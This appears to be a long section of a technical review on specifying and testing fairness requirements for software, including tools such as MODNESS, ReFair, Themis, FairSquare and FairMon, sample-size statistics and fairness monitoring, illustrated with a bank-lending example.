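Goal models break down what people want into parts small enough for somebody to act on. *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* (Farahani, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) treats fairness requirements as policies that different stakeholders set for the use of a resource. In its example, the stakeholders are a government, shoppers and a supermarket, and one resulting rule removes an item from a shopper's basket under certain conditions. The bank could similarly break "share credit fairly" down to "a second officer must approve any change from approval to refusal". Ramadan and colleagues object that this method's results can be subjective and uncertain, and that turning fairness goals into operational requirements remains an open problem. The objection seems right for a learned model,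 because developers can program a rule about a basket directly but have to measure a model's mistakes to make them equally frequent in two groups.

Value-based methods cover more of what people mean by fairness. In a master's thesis at Delft, *Towards Engineering AI Software for Fairness*, Lazo (2020) used research on justice in organisations to build a tree of 36 norms for how a system distributes benefits, reaches decisions, informs people and treats them personally. Twelve participants used a prototype based on the tree to design and audit an imaginary loan system, and specified an average of 3.75 requirements each. They found the prototype useful, especially for reflection, but their ratings fell from the early tasks to the later ones, in which a team has to turn its reflections into a design. The ratings also don't measure the quality of the requirements.

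Other guides use cards or a series of questions. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) describes several, including ECCOLA, a deck of 21 cards. Each card gives a reason to care about an issue, recommended actions and an example. Forty computing students found a similar deck of 26 cards practical and good at raising awareness. Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs wrote 22 guidelines and linked each to ISO standards and articles of the EU's AI Act, and 14 practitioners found them usable. A card about inclusion might well prompt someone at the bank to mention contract workers. But the card doesn't include the fact that short contracts are common in group B, so someone in the room has to know it already.

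### MODNESS, a language for fairness definitions

Once a team has made its choices, software can turn some of them into a test. *How fair are we?* (d'Aloisio, Di Sipio and colleagues, 2024) presents MODNESS, a modelling language. Users describe what they want in a structured form, and the tool generates the code.

A MODNESS user first defines the bias to look for by naming the sensitive attributes, the favoured and disadvantaged groups, and the favourable outcome. The user then links this definition to a dataset and chooses a metric, its ideal value and a tolerance. MODNESS generates a Python program that calculates the metric and prints "Biased" or "Fair". Users can also build their own metrics. D'Aloisio and colleagues reviewed 23 earlier tools and found that only 3 allow this.

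In one example, d'Aloisio and colleagues used German credit records to compare women and men on equal opportunity, with an ideal gap of zero and a tolerance of 20 percentage points. The original data produced a gap of 25 points and the label "Biased". A method for reducing bias then cut the gap to 5 points, which changed the label to "Fair". With the same settings, the bank's original loan model would also count as fair, because its true-positive rates of 90 and 75 percent are 15 points apart. MODNESS can apply a tolerance consistently, but a person has to decide whether the tolerance is sensible.

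The paper also contains an example of a precise requirement being turned into incorrect code. One custom metric is the share of highly ranked software libraries that are unpopular. Its ideal value is 1 and its tolerance is 0.2, so a result of 0.8 or more should pass. But the generated code prints "Biased" for anything below 1.2. A share can't exceed 1, so every possible result fails. In the experiment the value was 0.29, which should have failed anyway, so the error didn't change the result.

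A team can catch mistakes like this by adding worked examples to its acceptance criteria. The bank could specify that wrongful refusal rates of 6 and 10 percent pass, while rates of 6 and 12 percent fail, and run both examples through the test code before trusting it. Group definitions need the same care. In the COMPAS example, d'Aloisio and colleagues describe the disadvantaged group as non-white women in one place and non-white men in another.

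As described, the language has no way to specify a minimum number of people, a responsible manager or what to do if the check fails, so the bank would have to keep those in a separate document. MODNESS also doesn't help users choose a metric, while FairML, a rival tool, does so with a decision tree.

### Sentence templates and a planned knowledge graph

A simpler way to avoid gaps in a requirement is to give people a sentence with blanks to fill in. Ramadan and colleagues plan to adapt MASTER, an existing set of such templates. A fairness template might read: "Among (people), the (rate) in (first group) and (second group) must differ by no more than (tolerance) over (period)." An analyst will notice if the tolerance is missing, but the template doesn't prevent them from entering an unreasonable one, such as 60 percentage points.

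Ramadan and colleagues propose helping people fill in the blanks sensibly with a knowledge graph, a network of facts that software can search. One part would cover fairness in general and relevant law, and another would cover a particular field, such as lending. The graph might record that income is a proxy for age. If a design sent applicants who earn more than 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another, software could use this record to warn that the design may treat people differently by age. Ramadan and colleagues eventually want such checks to run automatically whenever a programmer changes the code.

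Ramadan and colleagues present a research plan, without a working tool or a test of one. They are encouraged by security engineering, where a similar graph updates the affected requirements when somebody finds a weakness in an encryption method. But security engineers broadly agree that broken encryption is bad, whereas income is both a proxy and one of the best reasons to approve or refuse a loan. A tool that warned about every use of income would soon annoy its users, and one that never did would miss the unjustified uses. Someone would have to record which uses a particular bank can justify, which is the same judgement the graph is supposed to support.

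### How ReFair recommends sensitive attributes

ReFair, unlike the planned graph, exists and has test results. Ferrara, Casillo and colleagues (2024), in *ReFAIR*, designed it to read a user story and recommend the sensitive attributes that a team should consider. It works in four steps:

1. It converts the words of the story into numbers that represent their meaning.
2. One model uses these numbers to choose the most likely field of application from 34, such as finance and marketing.
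3. Another model identifies the machine-learning tasks that the story might involve, such as sorting people into clusters.
4. ReFair looks up the sensitive attributes linked to that field and those tasks, and recommends the ones that appear under both.

For a story about a marketer who wants to find customers with similar preferences, ReFair identified finance and marketing as the field and recommended activity, age, gender, geography, sex and race.

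Ferrara and colleagues tested ReFair on 12,401 stories. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, was 97 percent for fields and 90 percent for tasks. It recommended exactly the expected attributes for 11,969 stories, or 97 percent, although a summary in the same paper gives this figure as 90 percent. ReFair can get a task wrong and still recommend the right attributes, because different tasks often have the same ones.

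These figures are less impressive given how the stories were produced. Ferrara and colleagues started with an existing catalogue of over 250 datasets from fairness research, which links fields and tasks to sensitive attributes. They added specific techniques to its list of tasks, then asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, for stories about each technique in each field. The prompt for the marketing story included the phrase "nearest neighbor search", and so did the story. The labels ReFair had to recover were therefore sometimes already in the text. The expected attributes came from the same catalogue ReFair uses for its recommendations, so identifying the field and task correctly guaranteed a correct answer, as Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge.

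The test therefore can't show whether the catalogue's attributes are the ones a real team should worry about. The list for the marketing story leaves out religion and disability, both of which the UK's data protection regulator counts as protected. A catalogue of research datasets may miss an attribute because researchers seldom had data on it.

Ferrara and colleagues took steps to make the stories realistic. They discarded about 3,000 of them, and 150 practitioners rated a sample of 375 without knowing that a language model had written them. The ratings for realism and clarity were about four out of five. This suggests that the stories resemble real ones, but it doesn't make the expected answers any more independent.

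Ferrara and colleagues also asked 20 machine-learning engineers to write requirements for imaginary projects, and collected 119. Nobody had determined the right attributes for these requirements, so the researchers could only inspect ReFair's answers informally. ReFair had trouble with the generic requirements that engineers wrote when they didn't know the field well. It did better with the more specific ones from engineers with more experience of writing requirements. It may therefore be least useful to teams that lack this knowledge and experience, which are the teams that most need it. A better test would be to have lawyers and people from each field list the attributes for all 119 requirements without seeing ReFair's answers, and then compare their lists with ReFair's.

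### Successors from 2025 and 2026

No later study appears to have tested ReFair itself in this way, but researchers have tried newer language models for similar work. Rabbi and colleagues added a step before any coding in which a language model, rather than a fixed catalogue, sorts a task's fields. The model adds its list to the requirements document, so the list also reaches the model that writes the code.

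Yamani and colleagues had four copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash write the requirements, in the roles of requirements engineer, quality inspector, ethics advocate and documentation assistant. The engineer drafted user stories with acceptance criteria, and the inspector and the advocate criticised them for up to two rounds. For comparison, the same model wrote requirements alone from a single prompt, and a researcher familiar with each application drew up requirements in an interview of 30 to 40 minutes.

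| | Sign-language translator | Fake-review detector |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements from the interview | 13 | 8 |
| Of these, covered by the four copies | 7 | 7 |
| Of these, covered by the single prompt | 8 | 6 |
| Relevant requirements found only by the four copies | 12 | 4 |
| Relevant requirements found only by the single prompt | 1 | 4 |

Across both applications, each method covered 14 of the researchers' 21 requirements. The discussion between copies of the model mainly added new ideas. Both methods missed a third of what one person thought of in about half an hour, so a bank could use such a draft to start a discussion but shouldn't treat it as complete. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now old, and the best models of late 2026 may well do better. The requirements covered transparency and data as well as fairness, and neither application decides who gets something like a loan.

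Little real material is available yet for testing such tools. *Leveraging LLMs for User Stories in AI Systems* (2025) offers 3,000 user stories for AI systems, of which people checked 1,260 for quality and ethical content. Like ReFair's stories, these were generated by language models, in this case from the abstracts of research papers. They average 27 to 31 words, somewhat longer than most stories in earlier collections.

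Fairness Hazard Analysis is closer to the work of real organisations. Safety engineers go through a process step by step, asking what could go wrong and deciding how to prevent it. Di Nucci and Palomba (2026) adapted this method to fairness in *Fairness as a First-Class Requirement*, used a language model to automate the analysis, and demonstrated it on AI-assisted hiring. Participants in two focus groups found it useful for structuring the analysis and stressed the need for varied expertise.

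*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, a follow-up from August 2026, applied the method to recruitment in several case studies. Its remedies can be written as requirements, such as independent review, written reasons for decisions and limits on workload. At the bank, one hazard might be that tired loan officers overrule more approvals for contract workers late in the day. The bank could then require a written reason for each override and limit how many applications an officer handles. MODNESS would not produce either requirement, because it starts from a dataset. The study also found that existing procedures may already contain fairness requirements that nobody describes as such, and that practitioners have to help decide which controls are out of proportion to the risk.

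If the bank uses a language model to summarise applicants' letters, its requirement needs more detail. The test cases in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues, 2025) specify the purpose of the prompt, the preceding conversation, the variations to try, the expected threshold and the test environment. Without these details, two testers could give the same model the same letter and get different results.

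### A trial with working teams

A team can specify error rates, tolerances and permitted inputs precisely enough for software to check, and procedures, such as a second signature, precisely enough for an auditor to check. No tool described here can determine whether contract workers deserve protection or whether 360 extra refusals a year are acceptable. The bank needs people who know its applicants to make those decisions, preferably together with some of the applicants.

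It is much less clear that a well-written requirement leads to a fairer system. None of these studies compared finished systems built with and without one. The experiment by Bui and colleagues is encouraging because precise instructions worked far better than a general request for fairness, but it tested language models. People may be less likely to do as instructed, like the engineers who didn't follow the technical guide from Cowgill and colleagues.

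A variation on the proposed experiment with data and working practices could settle much of this. This time, 100 working teams would all start from the same flawed records, with the same deadline, and the researchers would randomly give each team one of four briefs:

| Brief | What the team receives |
|---|---|
| Vague | The instruction to treat applicants fairly |
| Vague with discussion | The same instruction and a two-hour meeting about fairness |
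| Complete | The full loan requirement with its acceptance criteria |
| Self-written | The vague instruction, a guide to writing requirements and two hours to write one |

The meeting matters because a detailed requirement also makes people think about fairness. If teams with the meeting did as well as those with the complete requirement, the improvement would come from the extra attention rather than the precise wording. If teams did well with the complete requirement but badly with one they wrote themselves, companies would need better help writing requirements more than better testing tools.

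Besides wrongful refusals and harmful loans, the researchers should measure outcomes that the complete requirement leaves out, such as gaps between men and women or the size of the loans offered. Otherwise they could mistake a team that aimed only at the stated numbers for one that built a fairer system. If the gap between groups typically varies by about eight percentage points from team to team, 25 teams per brief would usually be enough to detect an average improvement of six or seven points.

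Teams that write their own requirement may choose something other than equalised odds, and it would be wrong to mark them down for that alone. The researchers could show each system's results to a panel of loan applicants from both groups, without saying which brief the system was built to, and ask which system they would rather face. If the panel preferred a system that misses the five-point limit but gives reasons for its refusals, the bank would need to add the giving of reasons to its requirement.

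## How to check that the requirement is met

The bank's loan requirement limits the gaps between two groups' error rates, so no single application can show whether the system meets it. Brun and Meliou point out that fairness properties are also hard to verify because they are often probabilities, which many existing verification methods can't handle, and because they depend on who applies as well as on the software.

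Suppose a program approves everyone who earns more than $30,000. In one town, 70 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B earn more than that, so the approval rates are equal and the program satisfies demographic parity. In another town, 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B do, so the same program violates demographic parity there.

One counterexample is enough to show that software breaks a fairness rule about individuals. *Fairify* (2022), which presents a method for checking neural networks, defines a violation as a pair of people who differ only in protected attributes but get different predictions. Showing that no such pair exists is much harder, because a form with ten fields and ten possible answers to each can be filled in ten billion ways.

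### How Themis tests for discrimination

Galhotra and colleagues tested their 20 systems with a tool called Themis. A tester gives Themis the software and a list of its input fields with their permitted values, but doesn't have to say which decisions are correct. Themis then calculates two scores. The group score is the highest approval rate of any group minus the lowest. The causal score is the share of applications whose decision changes when only the protected attribute changes.

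To find the causal score for race, Themis works as follows:

1. It fills in an application at random and runs the software on it.
2. It changes the race to each other possible value, leaves the rest alone, and runs the software again.
3. It counts the application if any of these changes alters the decision.
4. It repeats this with new applications until the margin of error is small enough.

The margin of error is z × √(p(1 − p)/r), where r is the number of applications tried, p is the share of them whose decision changed, and z depends on the confidence level. At 99 percent confidence, z is about 2.58, so if 10 percent of decisions change, Themis has to try about 240 applications to bring the margin down to five percentage points.

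To compute the group score, Themis fixes the applicant's race, fills in the other fields at random and records the share of applications approved. It then repeats this for every other race. It stores each result so it never has to run the same application twice.

Finding every combination of fields by which a system discriminates is a bigger task, since 20 fields have more than a million combinations. Galhotra and colleagues proved that adding a field to a combination can never lower either score. So if changing sex alone alters 12 percent of decisions and the tester's threshold is 10 percent, Themis can prune (skip) every other combination that includes sex, such as sex with age.

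With a threshold of 75 percent, pruning reduced the number of tests by an average factor of 2,849 for the group score and 148 for the causal score. A few huge savings dominate those averages. One system needed 672 tests instead of about 7 million, while another needed 6.6 million instead of 7.7 million. The geometric means, which better reflect a typical saving, were 151 and 26.

Themis found high causal scores for some combinations of attributes. In the decision tree designed to avoid gender discrimination, changing one or more of gender, marital status and race altered 77.2 percent of predictions. The highest score, 98.1 percent for country and race, came from an ordinary system that used no techniques for removing discrimination, although the paper's abstract presents it as a failure of such techniques. Themis counts a person if any of the possible changes alters the prediction, and there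 are many countries and races to try, so the score doesn't mean that the system treated 98 percent of people badly.

Themis can't check most of the bank's requirement. It has no data on who would repay, so it can't measure equalised odds. It also fills in fields at random, which breaks the link between group membership and its proxies. Both scores would therefore be zero for the bank's model, which doesn't use group membership. Galhotra and colleagues let testers avoid this by supplying realistic applications, but Themis then gives no confidence level for the score.

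Themis would be more useful for checking the rule against considering home address. The tester could change only the address on thousands of applications, and a single changed decision would prove a violation.

### Proofs about designs and programs

Some methods try to prove that software is fair before anyone uses it. *MBFair* translates design diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software designs, into temporal logic, which can express what must hold as a system moves from step to step. It then checks the result for individual fairness. A user study supports using a tool for this, since people who analysed the diagrams by hand had a 46 percent chance of overlooking real discrimination.

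*Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* points out that MBFair handles only if-then-else rules and only individual fairness. The bank could use it to check the rules that send some applications to a second loan officer, but not to check the learned model.

*Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2016) describes a method meant to prove that a decision-making program is fair, much as existing tools prove that a program never divides by zero. The method became FairSquare, which *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) tests on models that predict income. FairSquare needs the program, a fairness condition and a population model, a second program that describes how common different kinds of people are.

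In one example, a company uses a program to hire people who attended a top-five college or have a lot of experience relative to their college's rank. The program doesn't use ethnicity, but in the population model, minority applicants attend colleges ranked five places lower than those of other applicants. To meet the fairness condition, the hiring rate for minority applicants must be more than 90 percent of the rate for everyone else.

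FairSquare treats each possible applicant as a point in space. The applicants the company hires form a region, and the chance of being hired is the size of that region, weighted by how common each kind of applicant is. Because the region can have an awkward shape, FairSquare fills it with boxes, whose probabilities are easy to calculate. It does the same for the applicants the company rejects. If boxes covering 40 percent of applicants fit inside the first region and boxes covering 55 percent fit inside the second, the hiring rate must be between 40 and 45 percent. FairSquare keeps adding boxes until these bounds put the ratio between the two groups' hiring rates above or below 90 percent. In the example the ratio was below 90 percent, but after Albarghouthi and colleagues made experience count five times as much, FairSquare proved the program fair.

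The evaluation of FairSquare used 39 problems, pairing each of 13 programs with three population models. Within a time limit of 900 seconds for each main step, FairSquare proved 21 fair and 11 unfair. The seven problems it failed to solve all involved either a linear model with five or six variables or a neural network with three inputs and two internal nodes. Many credit models are much larger than these.

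Whether a program can be proved fair depends on the population model. In the simplest model, people's characteristics were independent, and FairSquare proved that all 11 programs it could solve were fair. In the next model, some characteristics were correlated, and six of the same 11 programs were unfair. A bank that proved its program fair for last year's applicants would therefore need a new proof after opening branches in a different region.

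*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) presents VeriFair, which draws random people from the population model instead of packing regions with boxes. Unlike FairSquare, it has a tiny chance of giving a wrong answer. Both tools need a population model. To check equalised odds, that model would have to describe which applicants would repay, which the bank doesn't know for the people it refuses.

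Proofs of individual fairness avoid this problem because they don't depend on who applies. The method in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020) either certifies that no biased pair exists or gives an example of one. In a comparison, Themis sometimes took as long or longer to run 50,000 random tests and found no biased pair. Such a result would show that biased cases are probably rarer than 6 in 100,000 among the generated inputs, whereas a certificate rules them out. Neither the tests nor a certificate would reveal a gap caused by a proxy.

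### How many borrowers a test needs

For the bank's main limits, there is no good substitute for counting real decisions. Suppose the testers want to tell a true-positive rate of 90 percent from one of 85 percent. They accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does (80 percent power). The number of known repayers they need in each group is:

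n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The second bracket measures how much results vary from person to person. The denominator is the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

With only 100 known repayers in each group, the measured gap is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. If the testers measured a gap of 5 points against group B, the real gap could plausibly be anything from 14 points against group B to 4 points in its favour.

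The loan requirement sets a minimum of 300 people, which looks too low. With 300 in each group, the testers would have a less than even chance of detecting the difference between 90 and 85 percent. A system also passes if its measured gap is five points or less, so one with real rates of 90 and 82 percent would still pass about one time in six.

Showing that a gap is acceptably small can take even more data. If the real gap were two points, the testers would need about 1,700 people known to have repaid in each group for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a gap of five points.

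Fairness is much harder to check in small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how high a group's refusal rate must be, given the group's size, before the evidence is conclusive. If a lender refuses half of all applicants, it would refuse everyone in a group of four by chance one time in 16. That isn't rare enough to meet the usual 5 percent standard, so even four refusals would not be conclusive. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) warns that sample size can hide or exaggerate disparities. In a group of five good borrowers, for example, one extra refusal changes the refusal rate by 20 percentage points.

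When samples are small, even the direction of a measured gap can be wrong. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) measured gender gaps in how well models recognised people's occupations. For surgeons, the true-positive rate was usually lower for women, but some of the smaller samples showed the opposite. The smallest samples, of 10,000 records, yielded only 41 predicted surgeons in the test data.

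For small samples, that paper recommends comparing how often the model makes a given prediction for each gender, because this simpler measure varied much less. For the bank, this would mean comparing approval rates instead of true-positive rates. Approval rates are worth watching, but they measure a different kind of fairness, so a bank with too little data shouldn't report them as evidence of equalised odds.

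When test groups are too small to show whether software is fair, it is more honest to report the result as uncertain than as a pass or a fail. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a case study of young offenders in which the test groups were so small that nobody could say with any certainty whether the scores were fair, even after the researchers had excluded the smallest groups. They conclude that having enough people from each group is at least as important in the test data as in the training data.

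### When the bank doesn't know who belongs to which group

The example assumes that the bank knows which group each applicant belongs to, but many organisations don't record protected attributes, and the law may limit what they can collect. These organisations can estimate group membership from names or addresses.

Mistakes in estimating people's group membership usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a bank has 800 good borrowers in group A and 600 in group B, and wrongly refuses 10 percent of those in A and 18 percent of those in B. Its estimates of group membership are right for 80 percent of the people in each group. Of the 760 good borrowers it assigns to A, 120 belong to B, and of the 640 it assigns to B, 160 belong to A. The measured refusal rates are then about 11.3 and 16 percent. The measured gap is less than five points when the real one is eight, so the system would pass a requirement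 that the gap stay below five points.

This calculation assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to who gets refused. If the bank identifies people in group B mainly by their neighbourhood, and people there are refused more often than other members of group B, the measured gap could be too large instead.

Asking applicants which group they belong to is better where the law allows it. The bank could invite them to answer after it has made its decision, and have a separate team keep the answers where lending staff can't see them. Some people won't answer, and those who have just been refused may be the least willing. The bank should compare the response rates of approved and refused applicants before it trusts the results.

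### When the bank doesn't know who would have repaid

The bank's records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, which makes predictive parity much easier to check than equalised odds.

The bank's original model approved 450 people in group B who repaid and refused 500 others. If none of those 500 would have repaid, the true-positive rate was 100 percent. If all of them would have, it was 47 percent. For group A, the same reasoning gives a range of 78 to 100 percent. The bank's records are therefore consistent with either no gap between the groups or a very large one.

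Testing a new lending model on past borrowers isn't enough to show that it is fair, because the lender used the old model to choose those borrowers. If the old model rejected almost everyone who had recently changed jobs, the records contain few such people, so the test could miss that the new model treats them badly.

The bank can avoid this problem by giving trial loans to a tenth of refused applicants, as the requirement specifies, but counting each of those people ten times makes the results noisy. Over half a year, the retrained model would wrongly refuse about 360 good borrowers in group B, and about 36 of them would get a trial loan. If chance raised the 36 to 42, the bank's estimate would rise from 360 to 420.

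As a result, the gap in wrongful refusals is uncertain by almost four percentage points either way, even though the bank knows the outcomes of more than 3,000 good borrowers in each group. For group B, these data estimate the rate of wrongful refusals only about as precisely as a random sample of 400 good borrowers would. The requirement counts known outcomes, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

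### Testing each new version

When the bank reruns its fairness tests after the code or data changes, it should run the old and new versions on the same applicants, which makes the tests more sensitive.

The earlier programming error, which made weekly-paid applicants appear poorer than they are, would raise wrongful refusals among 100 good borrowers in group B from about 12 to 17. If the bank tested the versions with and without the error on different sets of 100 people, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. If it tested both versions on the same 100 people, the testers would see five approvals turn into refusals and none change the other way. They could then open those five applications and notice that all five applicants are paid weekly.

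A regression test compares a new version with an old one, so it can't show that the old version was fair. The stored applications also become less representative as the bank's customers change. And if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes on the same applications, its results on those will be better than its results on new ones.

### Monitoring the live system

*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) observes that people have usually discovered unfair systems only after years of use. It proposes running a monitor alongside the system, partly because proofs about complex learned models are often impractical.

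*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that update their estimate of a fairness measure after each event and give a range likely to contain the true value. The range narrows as decisions accumulate. In experiments that included bank lending, each update took less than a millisecond.

There are two kinds of fairness monitor. One gives a range that has, say, a 95 percent probability of containing the true value of the fairness measure at any particular moment. But a bank that checks it every day for a year has many chances to see a wrong range and raise a false alarm. The other kind gives wider ranges, with a 95 percent probability that none of them is ever wrong. The bank should use the second kind if it wants to act as soon as a fairness limit appears to have been broken.

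Both kinds assume that the probabilities behind the decisions stay the same, which is what "static" means in the title. At the bank, these probabilities may well change. Suppose the gap is two points for a year and then jumps to eight after a faulty update, with the same number of applications every month. The average over the whole history wouldn't exceed five points until another year had passed. An average over the last three months would exceed it in the second month, but would be less certain because it would be based on fewer people.

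*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can check fairness over either the whole history or a recent period. Users write fairness conditions in a form close to the mathematical definition, and the tool plots the values and marks violations in red. For COMPAS, the courts' risk software, the condition on true-positive rates took 13 lines instead of 30. For simpler data, the paper gives a one-line condition for equalised odds, but it compares only false-positive rates, so the bank would need a second line for true-positive rates.

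Baumeister and colleagues also used FairMon to examine how the Google Play Store moderated content in December 2025. Software made more than 90 percent of the decisions about Italian and English content. For German content, the share often fell below 80 percent but came close to 100 percent at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that moderation quality may depend on language and the day of the week. This is possible, but the data show only whether software or a person made each decision, not whether the decision was right, so the difference is a reason to investigate rather than evidence of unfairness.

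Repayment results take a year to arrive even with a monitor, so the bank could get immediate warnings only about things like approval rates and changes made by loan officers.

### Systems that adjust themselves

Monitors only warn people, whereas *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* proposes software that changes its own behaviour. In its supermarket example, the shop responds to long online queues by giving older shoppers priority between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. It then limits each trip to 20 items because of shortages. The government later requires the shop to sell health-related items without restriction, which conflicts with both earlier rules. To deal with such conflicts, the software would keep linked models of the requirements, the actions that carry them out and the resources they affect.

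The paper illustrates this idea with an example but doesn't test it on a live system, and it assumes that somebody has already made the requirements precise. A shop can also see at once how many items are in a basket, whereas a bank's software that moved the cut-off score whenever the error gap grew would be responding to loans made at least a year earlier. Henzinger and colleagues mention their own tools that alter decisions to keep them fair, but these require the exact probabilities of the system's inputs and outputs, which a bank is unlikely to know.

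The bank's plan to restore the last version that passed is cruder but safer. People already know how that version behaves, and the head of lending remains responsible for the decision.

### Testing software built on language models

Brun and Meliou point out that Themis can't directly test software that reads ordinary text. A tester can change one field on a form, but testing a language model that summarises letters for a loan officer requires carefully matched letters. Testers usually write pairs of prompts that differ only in a name or a religion. For example, one letter might mention volunteering at a church and the other at a mosque.

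Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the testers should first measure how often this happens. Suppose the bank's model recommends approval or refusal for 500 letters. When the testers run the same letters again, 35 recommendations change, about equally in both directions. When they change "church" to "mosque", 40 change. If 30 of those 40 change from approval to refusal and only 10 the other way, the pattern is very unlikely to be chance, even though the two totals are nearly the same. The testers therefore need to record the direction of each change as well as the number of changes.

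The result can also depend on how the instruction is worded. A model might treat both sets of letters alike when asked to "summarise this application", but be harsher towards one set when asked to "list any concerns". The bank should test the exact instruction it uses and several rephrasings. If the gap appears with only some wordings, a small edit to the prompt could bring it back, so the bank should rerun the test after every edit.

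A test that changes a person's name is harder to interpret than one that changes their stated religion. A name can suggest race, age and social class at once, so if the model's output differs between two names, the test doesn't show which of these caused the difference. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any single name.

Results for one model may not apply to another. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, descriptions of the developer lowered one model's average rate of correct answers but raised another's. A bank therefore needs to rerun its tests when it changes its language model or the supplier updates the model.

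Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, need tests of the whole process. Suppose an agent gathers documents for loan applications. It might recommend approval equally often for groups A and B but ask people in group B for extra payslips twice as often, and some of them might give up. Testers who used paired prompts but compared only the final recommendations would miss this, so they should also count the requests for documents and measure the time each application takes.

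### What testers do in practice

de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 people at a large South American software company in June and July 2024. Their four projects involved sign-language translation, the energy industry, education and facial recognition.

The participants mainly tested whether the system worked for different kinds of people, whether the model behaved consistently with unfamiliar inputs, and whether the data were balanced. One team tested how the algorithm responded to people with different skin tones. Participants also mentioned measures such as accuracy, precision and recall (the true-positive rate). These can reveal unfairness only if a team calculates them separately for each group. One participant warned that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced.

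Some of what the participants described as testing was an attempt to improve the system. They generated artificial images of people who were missing from the original data and added them to the training set. That may well help, but it doesn't show whether the finished system treats those people fairly. To find that out, the team would need to test it on images of real people that weren't in the training set.

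Several participants hadn't checked how well their models would work after large changes in the data, such as very different lighting. A comparable change for the bank would be a recession that suddenly alters who applies and who can repay.

Data scientists and programmers did most of the checking, and professional testers had little involvement. The participants complained about poor data, a lack of suitable tools and measures, gaps in their teams' knowledge, models whose behaviour they couldn't explain, and a shortage of time. One said pressure for quick results had kept the team from investigating bias in depth.

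This evidence comes from one company, none of the four projects involved loan decisions, and the interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes. Boufaied and colleagues also found little use of explicit fairness measures in their 26 interviews, and they warn that people may overstate their efforts because fairness is a socially desirable topic. If so, practice could be even weaker. But most of their interviewees worked in teams of 4 to 12, and large companies with dedicated fairness staff may do better.

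The methods the participants described are not especially advanced. A team that can calculate recall for everyone can calculate it separately for men and women in a few minutes if it has recorded each person's gender. Lack of tools is therefore only part of the explanation, because teams also need the group data, a limit to compare the results with, and enough time before release to act on them.

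### What a pass proves

If the bank's system passes the test as written, the measured gaps were within five points for the applicants, period and definition in the requirement. That is useful evidence, but the real gaps may have been larger, and the test doesn't cover other groups or people who never applied.

A stricter rule would pass the system only if the whole 95 percent range for each gap is within five points. This puts the burden of proof on the bank, because having too little data can no longer help it pass. The table shows how often the retrained model would pass under this rule. Its real error rates are equal in groups A and B, so ideally it would pass every time.

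| Refused applicants who get a trial loan | Period | Passes the limit on wrongful refusals | Passes the limit on loans to defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half a year | 41% | 12% |
| 10% | One year | 89% | 70% |
| 25% | Half a year | 95% | 60% |
| 25% | One year | Over 99% | 95% |

Under the bank's current plan, the check would usually fail to show that a model meets the requirement, even if the model were perfectly equal. Giving trial loans to a quarter of refused applicants would help a lot, but it would raise the number of trial loans that default from about 48 a month to 120. Measuring over a full year seems the better first step because it adds no defaults per month of lending, although the bank would wait another six months for the result. Until then, the bank should describe the system as unproven rather than as having failed.

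The bank can also check whether its testers can detect a known fault. An engineer could secretly put the weekly-pay error into one copy of the system and give the testers that copy along with a clean one. If the testers can't tell which copy is faulty, a pass from them is weak evidence that the system meets the requirement. Repeating this with faults of different sizes would show how large a fault has to be before the testers notice it, and the bank could publish that figure next to the test result.

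People who want to release the software should not run the test. An outside auditor could choose the applications and decide on the calculations before seeing any results, which would stop the bank from trying several time periods and reporting only the one that passes. The auditor should also read a sample of refused applications and complaints. If contract workers keep reporting that the form won't accept their payslips, the bank has a problem that its error rates may never show, because people who can't complete the form don't count as applicants.
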